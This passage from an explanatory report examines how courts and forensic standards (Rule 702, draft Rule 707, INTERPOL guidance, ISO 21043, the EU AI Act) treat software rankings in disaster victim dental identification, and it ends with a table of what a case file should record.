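The odontologist's own judgement has to pass the same test. An official note to Rule 702, which the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules quotes, requires witnesses who rely mainly on experience to explain how that experience leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis, and how they applied it reliably to the facts. This explanation matters a lot because odontologists have no agreed minimum number of matching features. A witness could point to the fillings that agree on two X-rays and cite tests of how often experts match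 such X-rays correctly. Saying only that the program ranked a person first would meet none of the three requirements.

Courts have applied these standards unevenly to DNA software. As Afroze recounts, courts in California and Pennsylvania refused to make developers hand over the source code of programs that interpret DNA mixtures. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of one such program, TrueAllele, to show its code to the defence under a protective order. That year, a federal appeals court allowed evidence from another, STRmix, without requiring separate error rates for different kinds of mixtures. The lack of separate rates is a weakness that a dental program with a single overall success rate would share.

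### Rule 707 is still a draft

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion. It is less clear whether the rule covers AI output presented in court without an expert, such as by someone who ran the program without knowing how it works. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

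As published for comment in August 2025, proposed Rule 707 would extend the four conditions of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Many commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some thought the rule premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that such evidence was already reaching criminal courts.

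On 7 May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to move the rule forward. It prepared a revised draft that uses the term "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof of reliability. The committee decided not to publish this draft for comment until technology experts had discussed it in the autumn.

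LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* refers to a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that the rule could not take effect for more than three years, or until mid-2029 at the earliest.

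The draft is still informative because its explanatory note offers a middle ground between relying on validation and requiring understanding. Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. An expert can still establish reliability by explaining how the developers trained the system and showing that its error rate is low, for instance with validation studies.

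According to the note, courts should also ask whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone validated the system under similar conditions, and whether independent evaluators have access to it. They should ask what records the system keeps and whether someone can reproduce its output.

The draft defines AI more broadly than the EU does. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, even if the system doesn't infer anything, so a simple sorting rule for dental charts could qualify. But Rule 707 would rarely affect a signed dental identification, because the odontologist could testify and Rule 702 would apply instead.

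### When the ranking is only a lead

A ranking that the expert uses only to choose which file to open may never undergo any of these tests. Afroze describes a 2021 federal case, *United States v. Miller*, in which the court treated a face recognition result as an investigative lead that a detective had confirmed. The court therefore took the detective's identification as the evidence and did not examine the software's reliability. Afroze objects that the detective looked at that face only because the software had proposed it, and that the proposal influenced the detective's judgement.

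The objection also applies to dental identification, but less strongly. An odontologist can point to particular fillings and roots for another expert to check, which a witness who recognises a face usually cannot do. The dental comparison can therefore be sound even if a bad program produced the lead. But a court that hears only about the comparison has no reason to ask whether the software left a better candidate off the list.

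Most disaster identifications never go to trial. The identification board and the coroner usually decide them, and so may be the only people who can ask how the ranking was produced. If a case reaches court years later, because of an inheritance or a murder charge, the court can examine the ranking only if someone kept it.

### What INTERPOL and ISO 21043 add

INTERPOL's guide focuses mostly on the expert's comparison. A team could follow all of its guidance on identifiers, standard forms, comparison reports and review without keeping the program's ranking or knowing how it was computed.

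ISO 21043 applies to forensic science in general and has parts on vocabulary, evidence collection, analysis, interpretation and reporting. The last three date from 2025. A laboratory that claims to follow the standard must use methods that suit the purpose, keep records that let another expert follow the work, and write reports that make the basis of an opinion clear.

The part on interpretation separates investigative opinions, such as a ranking, from evaluative ones, which weigh the findings, for example with a likelihood ratio. The usual dental grades do not fit this scheme neatly, because "identity established" is a conclusion about who the person is rather than how strongly the dental findings support that identity. A team that wants to follow both the scheme and the grades could have the odontologist report the strength of the dental findings and leave the conclusion about identity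 to the board, which also knows the number of missing people and the fingerprint and DNA results.

### What the case file should contain

The file should let another expert rerun the search and repeat the comparison. Rerunning the search requires the same program, but Afroze warns that the version tested in research may differ from the one used in a case. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, guard against this by freezing a tested model and recording its *hash*, a short code calculated from the model file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so the software checks the hash before each use.

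A matching hash proves that a model is unchanged, but not that it works well. Vela and Pellicer found that their certification process had been training the wrong kind of model. The benchmark data had not revealed this, but when they ran the model on real network traffic, it classified all the legitimate traffic as malicious. A disaster team should therefore test a program on cases the team has already solved before relying on it.

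The same version can also produce different rankings on different days, because antemortem records keep arriving. A search on the second day after the Paris attacks could have ranked the wrong person first only because the right person's chart had not yet arrived. The file should therefore identify the records in the database at the time of the search and any settings an operator can change, such as DAVID's points.

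The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and deployers must normally keep them for at least six months. Six months is far too short for forensic identification, because a new identification can cast doubt on an old one, and laboratories are still identifying victims of the World Trade Center attacks after 25 years.

In the table below, "inference" means that none of the texts above requires the item, but the evidence on charting errors and on how rankings influence experts supports keeping it.

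| Item in the file | What it is for | Required or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Software version, settings and the records searched | Rerunning the search | Inference; EU law will require some of this in the logs of high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 |
| Full ranking, with scores and ties | Finding candidates whom nobody examined | Inference |
| Itemised reasons for the leading candidates, by tooth | Tracing an error in a chart or a weight | Inference |
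| Overrides, with reasons and any change of mind after seeing a score | Measuring whether reviewers correct the software or add errors | Inference; Article 14 requires that people can override a high-risk system, not that they record it |
| The expert's own comparison, with X-rays and reasons | Supporting the signed conclusion | INTERPOL guidance; recording the body's features before seeing the ranking is an inference |
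| A second expert's check and signature | Catching the first expert's errors | IOFOS recommendation where possible; EU law will require two people for remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027, with exceptions; hiding the ranking from the second expert is an inference |
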